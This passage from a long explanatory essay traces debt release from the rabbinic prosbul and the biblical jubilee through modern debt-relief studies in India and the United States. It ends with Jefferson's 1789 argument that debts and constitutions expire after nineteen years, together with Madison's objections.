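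The borrower had to own some land, which made the loan resemble a mortgage. According to Rothkoff, the rabbis accepted a flowerpot or a tree trunk as land, and a lender could temporarily transfer a small plot to a borrower who had none.

The sabbatical year still cancelled loans not covered by a prosbul or another exemption, but lenders could now opt out, and a careful lender would do so every time. Poor people could borrow as the seventh year approached, but they lost the release meant to help them. The Babylonian rabbis accepted this as a fair exchange and explained the word "prosbul", which is really Greek, as meaning a benefit to both rich and poor.

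*The Curious Case of Prozbul's Disappearance and Resurgence* (Brody, 2022) traces how later rulings weakened the release further. During the Bar Kokhba revolt against Rome, in the 130s, documents were hard to preserve, so a leading rabbi ruled that lenders could collect without producing a prosbul. The rabbis in Babylonia kept this concession after the danger had passed. When a lender came before the third-century rabbi Rav without a prosbul, Rav prompted him: "Have you prepared a prozbul and lost it?" A later rabbi, Nahman, said he would treat an unwritten prosbul as though the lender had written it. Under his approach, debts that Deuteronomy would have cancelled by default continued even if the lender did nothing.

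Rav's contemporary Shmuel called the prosbul an affront to the judges and said he would abolish it if he had the power. He lacked that power because a court could overturn another court's decree only if it was greater in wisdom and numbers, and nobody outranked Hillel. Shmuel still wanted lenders to be able to protect themselves from the release, but through the terms of the loan rather than a prosbul.

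Shmuel ruled that a lender could not make it a condition that the sabbatical year would not cancel the debt, because private parties could not change the law. The lender could, however, make it a condition that the borrower would not cancel it, because the borrower was then only giving up a right of his own. Shmuel's followers disagreed about what he had ruled on a ten-year loan. In the version that appears first in Sefaria's text of the Babylonian Talmud, the sabbatical year cancels the debt. In the second, the debt survives because the lender cannot yet demand payment and so has no claim to give up. The twelfth-century code of Maimonides, which OU Torah's *3,780. Long-Term and Conditional Loans* summarizes, adopts the second version. A lender could also take a field for a fixed term instead of a promise of repayment. Where local custom did not let the borrower repay early, this arrangement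 was something like the land sales in Leviticus. The sabbatical year did not cancel such a debt, according to Sefaria's *Bava Metzia.67b*.

The rabbis also had to explain how Hillel could set aside a law of Moses. According to Posen Library's *Bavli Gittin*, earlier sources from Palestine accept that he overturned a biblical law, while in the Babylonian Talmud he only reversed a rabbinic one. The Talmud's reasoning is that the Bible required the release of debts only while the jubilee was in force. Since the jubilee had lapsed, earlier rabbis had kept the debt release going on their own authority, as a reminder. The lapse of the jubilee thus became a legal reason to weaken the debt release.

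In the ninth century Natronai Gaon, a leading rabbi in Babylonia, declared that loan remission did not occur anywhere in his time. Brody finds Jews in Spain, Austria, Poland, Algeria and the Ottoman Empire who collected their loans through sabbatical years over the following centuries without writing a prosbul. In the late eighteenth century, the scholars of Izmir ruled that no borrower could claim a release until the Messiah came. Some rabbis argued that the release did not apply outside the Land of Israel, but Brody finds it more convincing that the rulings of Shmuel and Nahman had made the prosbul unnecessary.

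The release partly survived as a voluntary gift. In *Once Every Seven Years*, Cooper describes how Yosef Hayim, a rabbi in nineteenth-century Baghdad, advised lenders to write a prosbul to protect their real loans, then lend a friend about ten grush, worth perhaps 15 to 20 dollars today, and refuse repayment after the new year. Women in the city did the same with loaves of bread.

### Whether Israelites kept these laws

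The Mishnah's story about Hillel describes the lenders' refusal in almost the same words as the warning in Deuteronomy. In *The Prozbul*, Cohen suggests that rabbis who knew of Hillel's ordinance, and who expected a biblical warning to be followed by a transgression, supplied the story themselves. Cohen calls this reconstruction speculative, but it makes the Mishnah weak evidence that the scheduled release reduced lending. Modern write-offs offer a better way to measure that effect.

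Contracts are better evidence that people took the release seriously. Brody cites ancient documents from the Judean Desert in which borrowers promise to repay a debt even if a sabbatical year intervenes. These promises resemble the clauses that lenders outside Babylonia wrote to protect themselves against a king's decree. A lender would have had little reason to ask for such a promise if nobody ever claimed the release.

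More evidence survives of the fallow. The historian Josephus reports food shortages from sabbatical years during sieges in about 135 BC and 37 BC. These dates are 98 years apart, exactly fourteen seven-year cycles, so nobody was adding a separate jubilee year to the count. Samuel, in *A Short History of the Sabbatical Year in Late Antiquity*, quotes the Roman historian Tacitus, who attributed the Jews' idle seventh year to a taste for laziness. Tacitus was hostile and poorly informed about the reasons, but he had evidently heard of the practice. No such evidence exists from before the Babylonians destroyed the First Temple in 586 BC. Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Significance of the Sabbatical Year* notes that, according to Chronicles, the Israelites had failed to keep seventy sabbatical years.

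No historical text records a jubilee. The most significant omission is in Nehemiah 5, set in the fifth century BC, when Nehemiah governed Judah for the Persians. Poor families complained that they had pledged their fields and houses for grain, had borrowed to pay the king's tax, and were losing their children to bondage. Nehemiah called an assembly, shamed the lenders and made them swear to return the property and the interest. Neither he nor the debtors appealed to a jubilee, which Lieber takes as a sign that it was not in force. Nehemiah's relief worked more like a Babylonian edict, because he chose when to grant it and used his authority as governor to overcome the lenders. Later in the book, the community pledges to keep the seventh-year fallow and give up its claims for debt.

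Jeremiah 34 describes another emergency release. King Zedekiah proclaimed *deror* in Jerusalem while the Babylonians were attacking, and slave owners freed their Hebrew slaves but soon took them back. Lisbeth Fried and David Noel Freedman argue that this was a regular jubilee. Kaplan prefers Joseph Blenkinsopp's view that it was a desperate measure, which the owners reversed once the danger seemed over. The speed of the reversal supports Blenkinsopp. It also shows that a royal proclamation had little lasting effect when the king could not enforce it.

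Many scholars have concluded that the jubilee never existed outside the text. Roland de Vaux called it "a Utopian law", and the nineteenth-century German scholar Julius Wellhausen called it an "artificial institution". Wellhausen thought priestly writers invented it after the exile in Babylon by extending the sabbatical year. This would explain why Leviticus seems to demand two fallow years in a row, the forty-ninth and the fiftieth. It would also explain why someone who sold himself just after a jubilee might serve for nearly fifty years, when Deuteronomy would free him after six. The rabbis resolved that conflict by freeing him at whichever date came sooner.

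Lieber thinks the jubilee's roots are much older, because the idea that families could not permanently lose their land makes most sense in a society of clans that still remembered a shared right to the soil. On this view, the jubilee was meant to return land and people to the places God had first given them. Lieber admits the argument is not conclusive, because people could have held on to those ideals for centuries.

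Scholars have also tried to date the law from its vocabulary. Lemche, who doubted that debt release was a regular institution across the region, thought that Hebrew speakers had borrowed *deror* from Akkadian in the seventh or sixth century BC. Kaplan replies that a word borrowed so late would have kept its long *a* and become *derar*, so Hebrew speakers must have acquired it much earlier, or both languages inherited it from a common ancestor. This is a strong objection to Lemche's date for the word, but it doesn't show that the law is equally old, because writers can use an old word in a new law. Kaplan claims only that the jubilee would have been conceivable in a farming society whose neighbours practised similar releases, and that without new evidence nobody can tell whether it took place.

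The jubilee also required people to know which family had originally received each plot, as a note in Sefaria's edition of the Jerusalem Talmud points out, and that knowledge may not have lasted. The rabbis taught that the jubilee ended when the eastern tribes went into exile, because Leviticus proclaims liberty to "all its inhabitants". They reached that date by interpreting a verse, so it is poor evidence of when people stopped observing the law, if they ever observed it. Still, war and deportation would have made the original allotments very hard to reconstruct.

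### Surprise or a fixed date

Babylonian lenders could not write contracts around a debt cancellation whose date they did not know, although a king's death gave them some warning. But unannounced cancellations depended on the discretion of the ruler, who might wait too long, spare his allies or never act. A fixed date removes that discretion but gives lenders years to prepare, and Jewish lenders acquired a set of standard terms for doing so.

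An annual public lottery with a one-in-seven chance of cancelling debts would in theory avoid both problems, because nobody would choose the date or be able to plan for it. But every borrower would pay something like the 28 per cent, including the many who repaid before a release came, and lenders could still ask borrowers to waive the release in advance. An unpredictable date prevents only evasion through timing. To prevent evasion through the wording of contracts, a court or official must be willing to strike down the clauses, as Ammi-saduqa's judges did with loans disguised as sales. The rabbinic courts mostly let such clauses stand, because they thought the poor needed credit more than the release.

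A known date works much better for the kind of right that Leviticus deals with, which people can price by the time left on it. Someone who buys five harvests has received everything they bought once the fifth is in. The same is true of someone who takes a lease, a licence or an office for a fixed term, as long as they cannot use that time to gain control over whether the term ends.

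## What modern debt write-offs changed, and for how long

Babylonian tablets and rabbinic rulings record how lenders and borrowers responded to debt cancellation, but they contain little about how the borrowers fared afterwards. Modern researchers can follow people for years through bank, tax and credit records. The best studies also compare borrowers who received relief with similar people who did not, because people in debt trouble often do badly whether or not their debts are cancelled.

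### India's farm debt waiver of 2008

On 29 February 2008 the Indian government announced that it would cancel the overdue bank loans of small farmers. *Borrowers' Distress and Debt Relief* (Mukherjee, Subramanian and Tantri, 2018) puts the total at $14.4 billion for about 40 million farmers. The average waiver, roughly $360, was worth about 60 per cent of a farm household's annual income. Like a Babylonian king, the government chose the moment, gave no warning and covered a whole class of rural debt without assessing borrowers individually.

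According to *India's Loan Waiver Scheme*, farmers with up to two hectares of land owed nothing more on loans that were overdue on 31 December 2007 and still unpaid when the government announced the scheme. Farmers with more land got 25 per cent off if they paid the rest. Both groups could then take out new bank loans. Peasant organizations objected that the land limit would exclude many farmers in dry regions, where holdings tend to be larger.

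The two-hectare limit let researchers compare households just below it with households just above it. In a post for the World Bank, the economist Martin Kanz explains that eligibility depended on the land a household had pledged when it took out the loan, so nobody could get under the limit afterwards. Kanz (2016), in *What Does Debt Relief Do for Development*, surveyed 2,897 households and found that those with full relief invested less, farmed less productively and relied more on informal lenders. Many economists had expected the waiver to increase investment, because heavily indebted farmers have little reason to improve their land if the lender will take the gains. In an earlier version of the study, Kanz reported that the waiver had a persistent effect on how much households owed, so a lasting change in debt was not enough to raise investment. However, the study compared full relief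 with partial relief, and it provides little evidence about the smallest farms, which were far below the limit.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the December deadline instead. They studied one-year crop loans from 14 branches of one bank, and compared farmers who defaulted shortly before the deadline with those who defaulted shortly after it. Both groups were still in default when the government announced the waiver, but only the first qualified. To qualify on purpose, a farmer would have had to take out the loan 14 months before the announcement.

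About 90 per cent of these farmers borrowed again, whether or not they had received the waiver, and on much the same terms. But the waiver did affect repayment. The researchers counted farmers as distressed if they had made a successful crop insurance claim before the waiver, which meant that drought, pests or another outside cause had damaged the crop. Among distressed farmers, those who received the waiver defaulted 9 per cent less on later loans than those who missed it. Among the other farmers, those who received it defaulted 23 per cent more. The contrast is large, although an insurance claim is an imperfect sign of bad luck, since a family could also default because someone fell ill.

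The waiver seems to have done more harm than good across whole districts. *The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout* (Giné and Kanz, 2018) found that loans made after the waiver went into default faster in districts where it had covered more debt, and that riskier lending by banks did not explain this. It found no gain in productivity, wages or consumption. *How does a debt waiver impact consumption and precautionary savings* (Mishra, Tantri and Thota, 2017), however, found a one-time rise in spending on food, small household goods and intoxicants. Recipients also saved more as a precaution, perhaps because they expected credit to become harder to get.

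After the waiver, defaults also began to follow the electoral calendar more closely, which Giné and Kanz take as a sign that some borrowers stopped paying in the hope of another waiver. They had good reason to hope for one, since Indian states announced fifteen farm debt waivers between 2014 and 2019. One was in Uttar Pradesh, where the party that won the 2017 election had included a waiver in its manifesto, according to IGC's *Hazards of farm loan waivers*. Elections thus gave borrowers a rough date to plan around, much as the approach of the seventh year leads lenders in Deuteronomy to hold back loans.

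In a survey by Indarte and Kanz, taken soon after the Covid-19 crisis, most respondents predicted that debt relief would make them more likely to repay future loans. People in real difficulty may behave that way, as the distressed Indian farmers did, but repayment records are better evidence than such predictions.

### Market vendors and moneylenders

Indian farmers often need a new crop loan every year, so their return to the bank doesn't show that relief failed. Dean Karlan, Sendhil Mullainathan and Benjamin Roth (2019) tested more directly whether poor borrowers stay out of debt once it is cleared. They paid off expensive moneylender debts for randomly chosen market vendors in India and the Philippines, and compared them with vendors whose debts they left in place. Most of the vendors they helped were in debt again within six weeks. One to two years later, these vendors were borrowing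 at the same rate as the comparison group. In *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) count the return to debt within six weeks among the "dispiriting evidence" on debt relief in poor countries.

It is surprising that vendors borrowed again after someone else repaid their loans. Suppose a vendor owes 1,000 rupees at 5 per cent a day and can pay only the interest, 50 rupees a day. If someone else repays the loan and she saves that 50 rupees each day, she will have 1,000 rupees in twenty days and can buy her stock without borrowing. If interest payments were all that kept vendors in debt, a single repayment should have freed most of them for good. Something else must have made them borrow again. They may have had a slow week or a sick child and no savings, or they may have found it hard to save when the family needed money at once.

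### Medical debt in the United States

American hospitals often sell unpaid bills to debt collectors at a steep discount. RIP Medical Debt, a charity now called Undue Medical Debt, buys such bills in bulk and cancels them. Kluender and colleagues worked with the charity on two randomized experiments between 2018 and 2020, in which it cancelled $169 million owed by 83,401 people.

In the first experiment, the charity paid 5.5 cents per dollar of debt for bills that were about to go to a collector. It cancelled an average of $1,321 each for 14,377 people, while the collector pursued another 61,496 people as usual. In the second, it paid less than one cent per dollar for debts that were typically seven years old. It cancelled an average of $2,167 each for 69,024 people, while a comparison group of 68,014 still owed their debts.

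A year later, the researchers found no average improvement in the finances of either group. In the first experiment, people who had received relief averaged 0.01 fewer overdue accounts than the comparison group's 1.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relief helped a little when the debt would otherwise have appeared on a person's credit report. In those cases, credit scores rose by 3.4 points on average, and credit limits eventually rose by $340.

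Relief also made people slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills. The share with another unpaid bill sent to the collector rose by 1.1 percentage points, from 16.2 per cent. Some may have expected more relief, and others may have misunderstood which bills the charity had cancelled.

The researchers asked experts to predict the effect on depression, and the median forecast was a fall of 7 percentage points. They then surveyed 2,888 people from the first experiment, on average 13 months after debt relief. The depression rate was 45 per cent in the comparison group and 3.2 points higher among people who had received relief. The increase may be due to chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.6 points. Only about a fifth of the people contacted answered the survey, so this result is less certain than the one from credit records.

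The low price of the debt explains much of the disappointment. The charity paid only about $73 to cancel the average hospital debt of $1,321, because collectors expected to recover little of it. Most recipients had probably not been paying, so cancellation left their monthly budgets unchanged. Only about a quarter of them said in the survey that anyone had recently forgiven a medical debt of theirs. Like the Babylonian kings' cancellation of uncollectible arrears, such write-offs cost little and look generous, which helps explain why they appeal to governments. By August 2024, 22 American state and local governments had set up programmes to cancel about $10.2 billion of medical debt.

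### Bankruptcy, one debtor at a time

Personal bankruptcy is a planned reset that each debtor starts separately. The legislature sets the rules in advance, the debtor files, and a judge decides whether to allow the case. *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (Dobbie and Song, 2014) reports that 1.5 million Americans filed for more than $450 billion of debt relief in 2010. That is about thirty times the face value of the Indian waiver.

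Americans can choose between two bankruptcy procedures. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, debtors give up any property that the law does not protect, and the court cancels most of their unsecured debts. Most have little to give up, so creditors recover about one per cent on average. Under Chapter 13, debtors keep most of their property and repay part of what they owe over three to five years, after which the court cancels the rest. They can include missed mortgage payments in the repayment plan and so keep their homes. Both procedures stop creditors from collecting the cancelled debts from the debtor's wages.

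Most bankruptcy courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges dismiss many more cases than others, so similar debtors can get different results by luck. Dobbie and Song used these differences to study 490,216 people who first filed under Chapter 13 between 1992 and 2005. Over the next five years, bankruptcy protection raised filers' earnings by $5,562 a year, about a quarter of what they had earned before filing. It lowered the share who died by 1.2 percentage points, a 30 per cent drop from the rate among debtors whose cases were dismissed, and the share who lost their homes to foreclosure by 19.1 points.

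These gains came mostly from preventing further losses. Debtors who received protection earned about as much after filing as before, while earnings fell and stayed low for those whose cases judges dismissed. Protected debtors were 24.6 percentage points more likely to be in the same job and 15.3 points more likely to work in the same state. Debtors without protection may change jobs or move to escape their creditors. They also have less reason to work when a creditor can take part of each extra dollar, and protection raised earnings more where creditors could take a larger share.

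The estimates apply to borderline cases, in which a lenient judge would grant protection and a strict one would not. Of the debtors whose Chapter 13 cases failed, about a fifth later filed under Chapter 7, so some of the comparison group also had relief. Most American filers use Chapter 7, but Dobbie and Song could not study it in the same way because judges allow nearly all such cases. A weaker method, comparing filers' records before and after bankruptcy, suggested a smaller earnings gain of $1,639 to $1,936 and no effect on deaths.

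### Bankruptcy compared with a general jubilee

A general jubilee is quick to administer and reaches people who would never go to court, but it cancels the debts of people who could have paid. India spent public money on debt relief for farmers who then defaulted more often. Bankruptcy judges can dismiss a case if they think the debtor can repay. This screening reduces creditors' losses, but courts must examine every case and some people in need will not get relief. Fewer than half of the Chapter 13 cases in Dobbie and Song's data ended with debt being cancelled.

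Bankruptcy also avoids the problem of a known date, because lenders cannot tell which borrowers will file. They can cover the expected losses by charging everyone slightly more interest. Mortgage lenders also limit their exposure by keeping a claim on the house, much as the prosbul required the borrower to own land. Student loans are not ordinarily canceled under Chapter 7.

Neither device is likely to reduce the concentration of wealth much. The typical Chapter 13 filer had been earning about $22,000 a year, and lenders can spread their losses on such borrowers across all their customers. When a government pays for a general write-off, taxpayers bear the cost and lenders keep their wealth. A jubilee that made lenders bear the loss could reduce some large fortunes, but if it covered every kind of debt, it would also enrich property owners and companies that had borrowed heavily. None of the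 studies here measured how debt relief affected the wealth of the richest people.

### When cleared debts return

Whether relief lasts depends largely on what caused the debt. Suppose two households each owe 1,000 at 20 per cent a year. One borrowed after a bad harvest but normally earns 150 a year more than it spends, before interest. Interest in the first year is 200, so its debt still grows by 50 that year and faster after that, and it cannot pay the debt off without help. If someone cancels the debt, it can save 150 a year towards the next bad harvest. The other household spends 100 a year more than it earns, even before interest. If it borrows the difference on the same terms, it will owe almost 1,000 again six years after its own debt is cancelled.

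The distressed Indian farmers resemble the first household, as do many people who go bankrupt after losing a job. The vendors behaved more like the second, or like a family that suffers another shock before it has saved anything. The American patients fit neither case, because cancelling a bill they were not paying freed no income.

Research on other kinds of debt suggests that the amount cancelled is a poor guide to how much relief will help. Kluender and colleagues cite a study of American mortgages in which lowering the monthly payments prevented more defaults than reducing the total owed. They also cite a study of credit card debt that found no benefit from lower payments but a clear benefit from lower interest, even though the lower interest did not change borrowers' payments for several years.

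Changing what causes debt can do more than cancelling it. In an Oregon experiment, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, reduced the rate of depression among previously uninsured adults by 9 percentage points. Insurance can pay a medical bill before it becomes a debt, whereas the charity cancelled bills a year or more after treatment. Solon's ban on loans secured on the borrower's person likewise applied to future debts.

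## Jefferson's argument that constitutions expire after nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that public debts, ordinary laws and constitutions all lose their force after nineteen years. He was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were beginning work on a new constitution. Madison, who had done much to shape the US Constitution and now sat in the first Congress, replied in February 1790 with objections that still apply to such schemes.

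Three years before Jefferson, the pamphleteer Thomas Paine had asked whether one generation may bind another, a question Jefferson thought nobody in Europe or America had raised. In *Dissertations on Government* (1786), Paine proposed a constitutional article under which all laws would lapse after thirty years. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, describes Paine and Jefferson discussing the American Constitution with the Marquis de Lafayette in Paris in 1788. The historian Herbert Sloan, in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993), also considers much of Jefferson's letter commonplace and traces its central idea to natural-law writers of the previous century. Jefferson's attempt to calculate the nineteen-year term from a mortality table was more original.

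### From one person's debts to a nation's

Jefferson began with a premise he called self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use property and take its produce without using up the property. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but not cut down the trees. In Jefferson's view, the dead have no rights over the earth.

Jefferson then considered a landowner who dies in debt. The land returns to society, which may give it to his children, to someone named in his will or to his creditor. Whoever receives it does so under that society's law and not by natural right, so the landowner had no natural right to bind his land or his heirs to his debts. If he had, he could consume several generations' worth of the land's produce in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

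Jefferson argued that one generation cannot bind the next, because a society's rights can be no more than the sum of its members' rights, and no member can bind his successors. A society can make an heir pay a dead man's debts because it has authority over the heir. But nobody has authority over two successive generations, so Jefferson compared them to two independent nations. He applied the same reasoning to constitutions and other laws, since governments deal only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both. He called enforcing a constitution after its makers' time "an act of force, and not of right".

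The step from one person to a generation is the weakest part of the argument. David Hume had identified the difficulty in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). If people replaced one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do, each new generation could choose its own government. But people are born and die every day, so newcomers always join a society that already has rules. Jefferson needed a reason why a society's promises should not outlive its members, even though the society itself does. He knew that generations overlap, and tried to deal with this by calculating when one majority replaces another.

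### The calculation

Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. For a real society, where people are born and die every day, he started the term on the date of each decision and ended it when half the adults alive on that date had died. He chose half because a majority acts for the whole society.

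Jefferson took his figures from the French naturalist Buffon, who had tabulated the ages at which 23,994 people died. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, whose members died at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 people, including 348,417 adults. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

The method is simple because the size and age structure of this society never change. After *t* years, the surviving adults are all aged 21 + *t* or more, and the society always has the same number of people that old. If *T*(*x*) is the number of people aged *x* or over, the term is the *t* for which

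*T*(21 + *t*) = ½ × *T*(21).

We find the age that splits the adults into two equal groups and subtract 21. In Buffon's table, that age is 39 years and 8 months.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts *T*(21), the number of people aged 21 or older, at 5,812,874 for a society with 100,000 births a year. Half of that is 2,906,437, and *T*(51) is 2,907,925, so the age that divides the adults in half is almost exactly 51 and Jefferson's term today would be 30 years. If we count adults from 18, the dividing age is 49.4 and the term is a little over 31 years.

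Jefferson assumed that a new majority takes over when half the old adults have died. That is true only if the population is constant. The American population was growing by about 3 per cent a year in the 1790s, so newcomers would have outnumbered the survivors sooner, after about twelve years by a rough calculation that assumes the number of survivors falls linearly with age.

The term also does not depend on how many people supported a decision. Suppose 60 per cent of adults vote for a constitution, and its supporters and opponents die at the same rate. On the 2024 table, the surviving supporters would be a minority of all adults after just under ten years. Jefferson could ignore this because he treated the outvoted minority as parties to the contract, which assumes that they had already accepted majority rule. His count of adults also included women and, if applied to Virginia, would include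 enslaved people. Neither group could vote there, so the majority whose deaths he used to calculate the term had never governed.

### Debts that no one alive had agreed to

To illustrate the danger of inherited debt, Jefferson imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest, at 5 per cent, equalled the entire net income from French land. He argued that the living French would not have to surrender the country to their creditors, because their rights to the land came from nature, not from previous generations.

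In a second version, Louis XV's generation borrows money and pays no interest for nineteen years, after which the lenders receive 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. Jefferson did not explain this figure, but it follows from compound interest at 5 per cent. After nineteen years, a debt of 100 grows to 100 × 1.05¹⁹, or about 253, and 5 per cent of 253 is about 12.6. The lenders lose nothing by waiting, and the borrowers spend the money and leave every payment to their successors.

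Jefferson suggested that the new French constitution should void whatever part of a future public debt remained unpaid after nineteen years. To repay a loan of 100 over nineteen years at 5 per cent, a government must pay about 8.3 a year, compared with 5 if it only ever pays interest. A government that can spare 5 a year could therefore borrow about 60 instead of 100, or about 77 with a thirty-year term. Jefferson hoped that this limit on borrowing would restrain governments from going to war.

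Lenders would know the date in advance, but they would not stop lending as it approached, as they did before the sabbatical year, because each loan would have its own nineteen years and the lender would always have the full term in which to collect. A government could still get round the limit by taking out a new loan to repay the old one. In *To John Wayles Eppes Monticello, June 24, 1813*, Jefferson proposed a rule that would make this harder. Whenever Congress borrowed, it should at once introduce a tax large enough to pay the interest each year and the principal within a fixed term. Eppes headed the congressional finance committee, and the country was again borrowing to fight a war. Jefferson expected Congress to keep within the limits of his principle about generations, but not to declare the principle itself.

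The 1789 letter also covered church endowments, feudal dues, hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies. Jefferson thought a legislature could end any of these, and that compensating the holders was a matter of generosity. He compared the holders to people who had bought something in good faith from a seller who did not own it. He also asked Madison to set the term of copyrights and patents at nineteen years instead of fourteen, partly to make the number familiar, but Congress kept fourteen.

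### Why he thought repeal was not enough

Jefferson expected critics to say that a generation that can repeal a law is as free as one whose laws expire. He replied that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which no form of government allowed. The people could not assemble themselves, and their representation was unequal. Factions took over public councils, bribery corrupted them, and representatives put their own interests before their constituents'. Every proposal had to pass various checks. He concluded that a law with an end date was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

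Old Sarum is a good example of the obstacles to repeal that Jefferson had in mind, because the borough's owner helped choose the Parliament that would have to abolish it. But Madison saw at once that most of the obstacles Jefferson listed would also hinder people trying to renew a good law.

### Madison's objections to an expiring constitution

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, called Jefferson's idea "a great one" but raised many doubts. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature cannot take back, and ordinary laws.

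Madison feared that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought even the most rational government might need. A Jeffersonian could answer that such respect protects the bad parts of a constitution along with the good, and that voters might respect a text more if they had knowingly renewed it. The Constitution that Madison was defending had been in operation for less than a year, so it was already working without the respect that comes with age.

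Madison also thought that periodic revision would create harmful factions that might not otherwise exist. This is plausible, because every interest group would know in advance when to organize. Jefferson's best answer is that factions already control public councils and do much of their work when few people are watching. A fixed date gives everyone else the same notice, but not the same money or organization, so this answers only part of the objection.

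His third objection, a serious one, was that automatic expiry could cause an interregnum, a period without a lawful government. If a constitution ends before anyone has agreed on a replacement, no one has clear authority to collect taxes, command the army or even hold a vote on a new constitution, and whoever controls the soldiers might well decide what follows.

The *Plan de Constitution présenté à la Convention nationale*, written mainly by the philosopher Condorcet and presented in France in 1793, provided for scheduled revision without a gap in government. It declared that one generation has no right to subject future generations to its laws. In the twentieth year after the people accepted the constitution, the legislature would have to call a convention to revise it. The convention would meet at least fifty leagues from the legislature, could sit for no more than a year, and could only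 propose a text for the people to accept or reject. All existing authorities would stay in office until the people had accepted a new constitution and the new authorities had begun work.

This removes the interregnum, but it makes the old constitution the default again. If the people rejected the convention's first and second drafts, the convention would dissolve and the old constitution would continue. Officials who liked the old arrangements would therefore benefit from a failed revision. They would have fewer chances to cause one, however, because citizens could also demand a convention, and the legislature would have to put the question to a national vote.

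The National Convention never adopted Condorcet's plan. It completed a constitution only after purging his political allies, the Girondins, as *Constitution of 1793* recounts. The new text kept the statement that one generation cannot bind the next, but it did not schedule a convention.

### Improvements, debts and property

For laws containing lasting promises, Madison rejected as incomplete Jefferson's first premise, that the earth belongs to the living. He argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives them only the earth in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and people who benefit from these owe something in return. Some debts benefit the unborn as well as the living, such as those taken on to repel an invader, because conquest would harm many generations. A generation may even borrow mainly for its successors' benefit, as Madison thought the United States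 had perhaps done with its existing debt. He considered it fair for the living to inherit burdens as long as these did not exceed the benefits they received.

Suppose a bridge costs 100, lasts sixty years and is worth 6 a year to its users. With a sixty-year loan at 5 per cent, the public pays about 5.3 a year, so each generation gains. If the loan must be repaid within nineteen years, as Jefferson's limit requires, the public pays about 8.3 a year for nineteen years and then nothing. The first users would pay more each year than the bridge is worth to them and may decide not to build it, even though later users would have been willing to share the cost.

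Madison is right about the bridge, but his test requires someone to judge whether a debt will benefit posterity, and the only people available are those who want to spend the money. A government can describe almost any war as necessary for its descendants' safety. A fixed limit prevents some good investments, but it leaves borrowers less room to deceive themselves or others. A Jeffersonian could reasonably allow longer loans for lasting public works and keep the nineteen-year limit for everything else, although governments would then try to classify their spending as public works.

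A Jeffersonian can also accept that the living owe something for what they inherited, but deny that they owe it to the dead. Each generation receives roads, farmland and knowledge, and could meet this obligation by passing them on in good condition. It would have to maintain what it inherited, but would not have to obey the laws of earlier generations.

Madison's practical objection to letting ordinary laws expire was that most property rights depend on them. If the legislature failed to renew these laws in time, the rights would lapse, and people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. The risk of this would lower property values, more so as the expiry date approached, discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest people. Someone buying land under the jubilee at least knew who would own it afterwards, but nobody would know who would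 own property after these laws lapsed.

Madison then countered Jefferson by applying his argument about repeal to renewal. The obstacles that make it hard to repeal an oppressive law would also make it hard to renew a necessary one, so a measure meant to prevent oppression would become "an insecure provision" against anarchy.

Under Jefferson's scheme, laws would expire at different times, each nineteen years after it was passed. A legislature that passed laws at a steady rate would have to reconsider about a nineteenth of them each year. It could renew the uncontroversial ones together, but might then renew bad laws without noticing them. An expiring law could also stop creating new rights while leaving existing ones in place. This would protect landowners, but it would also protect the holders of feudal dues and perpetual monopolies, which were among the privileges Jefferson most wanted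 to end. He never explained how to separate the two groups.

### Tacit assent

Madison thought these difficulties could be resolved only by the doctrine of tacit assent, under which people who do not openly object to a law count as having agreed to it. He argued that Jefferson needed this doctrine too, because majority rule is not a law of nature, and a society could have chosen to require two-thirds. People therefore had to agree unanimously to majority rule before any majority could bind a minority. Those born later never expressly agreed, so unless their silence counts as assent, no majority has authority over them. Either everyone would have to approve every law again whenever new members came of age, or each newcomer would have to accept majority rule expressly.

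This reply is strong because Jefferson's nineteen-year limit depends on the idea that a majority of adults speaks for everyone, so he could not reject tacit assent altogether. But someone can accept majority rule as a way of making decisions without accepting every decision an earlier majority made.

Paine took a position close to Madison's, even though he attacked inherited authority more fiercely than Jefferson did. In *The Rights of Man*, he was answering Edmund Burke, who had cited a declaration by the English Parliament submitting the people and their posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. But he also held that old laws draw their force from the consent of the living, and that "the non-repealing passes for consent". *Thomas Paine versus Edmund Burke, Part 4* calls tacit consent "a standard escape hatch" in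 theories of this kind. Paine did not apply it to laws declared unchangeable, which he thought void from the start because they deny the living any chance to refuse.

Silence is good evidence of consent only when objecting is easy and might succeed. Hume compared someone who stays in his native country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Jefferson made a similar point when he listed the obstacles to repeal, since a law may survive because its opponents have no practical way to remove it. A scheduled vote would make their silence more informative. Madison admitted that tacit assent could be dangerous, but thought that wise plans of government could deal with that danger more easily than with the problems of expiry. He also told Jefferson that he would like Congress to adopt the principle to limit unjust burdens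 on later generations, though he had little hope that it would.

### Later arguments about binding the future

Some modern writers treat the Constitution itself as one of the improvements Madison described. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman presents it as an improvement made by the dead that creates a debt for those who benefit. Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt such debts in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if your neighbours set up a public address system and you enjoy listening to it, they cannot then require you to spend a day running it. Even if an unrequested benefit creates a debt, Madison's own test limits what the living owe, and permanent obedience might be a burden greater than the benefit.

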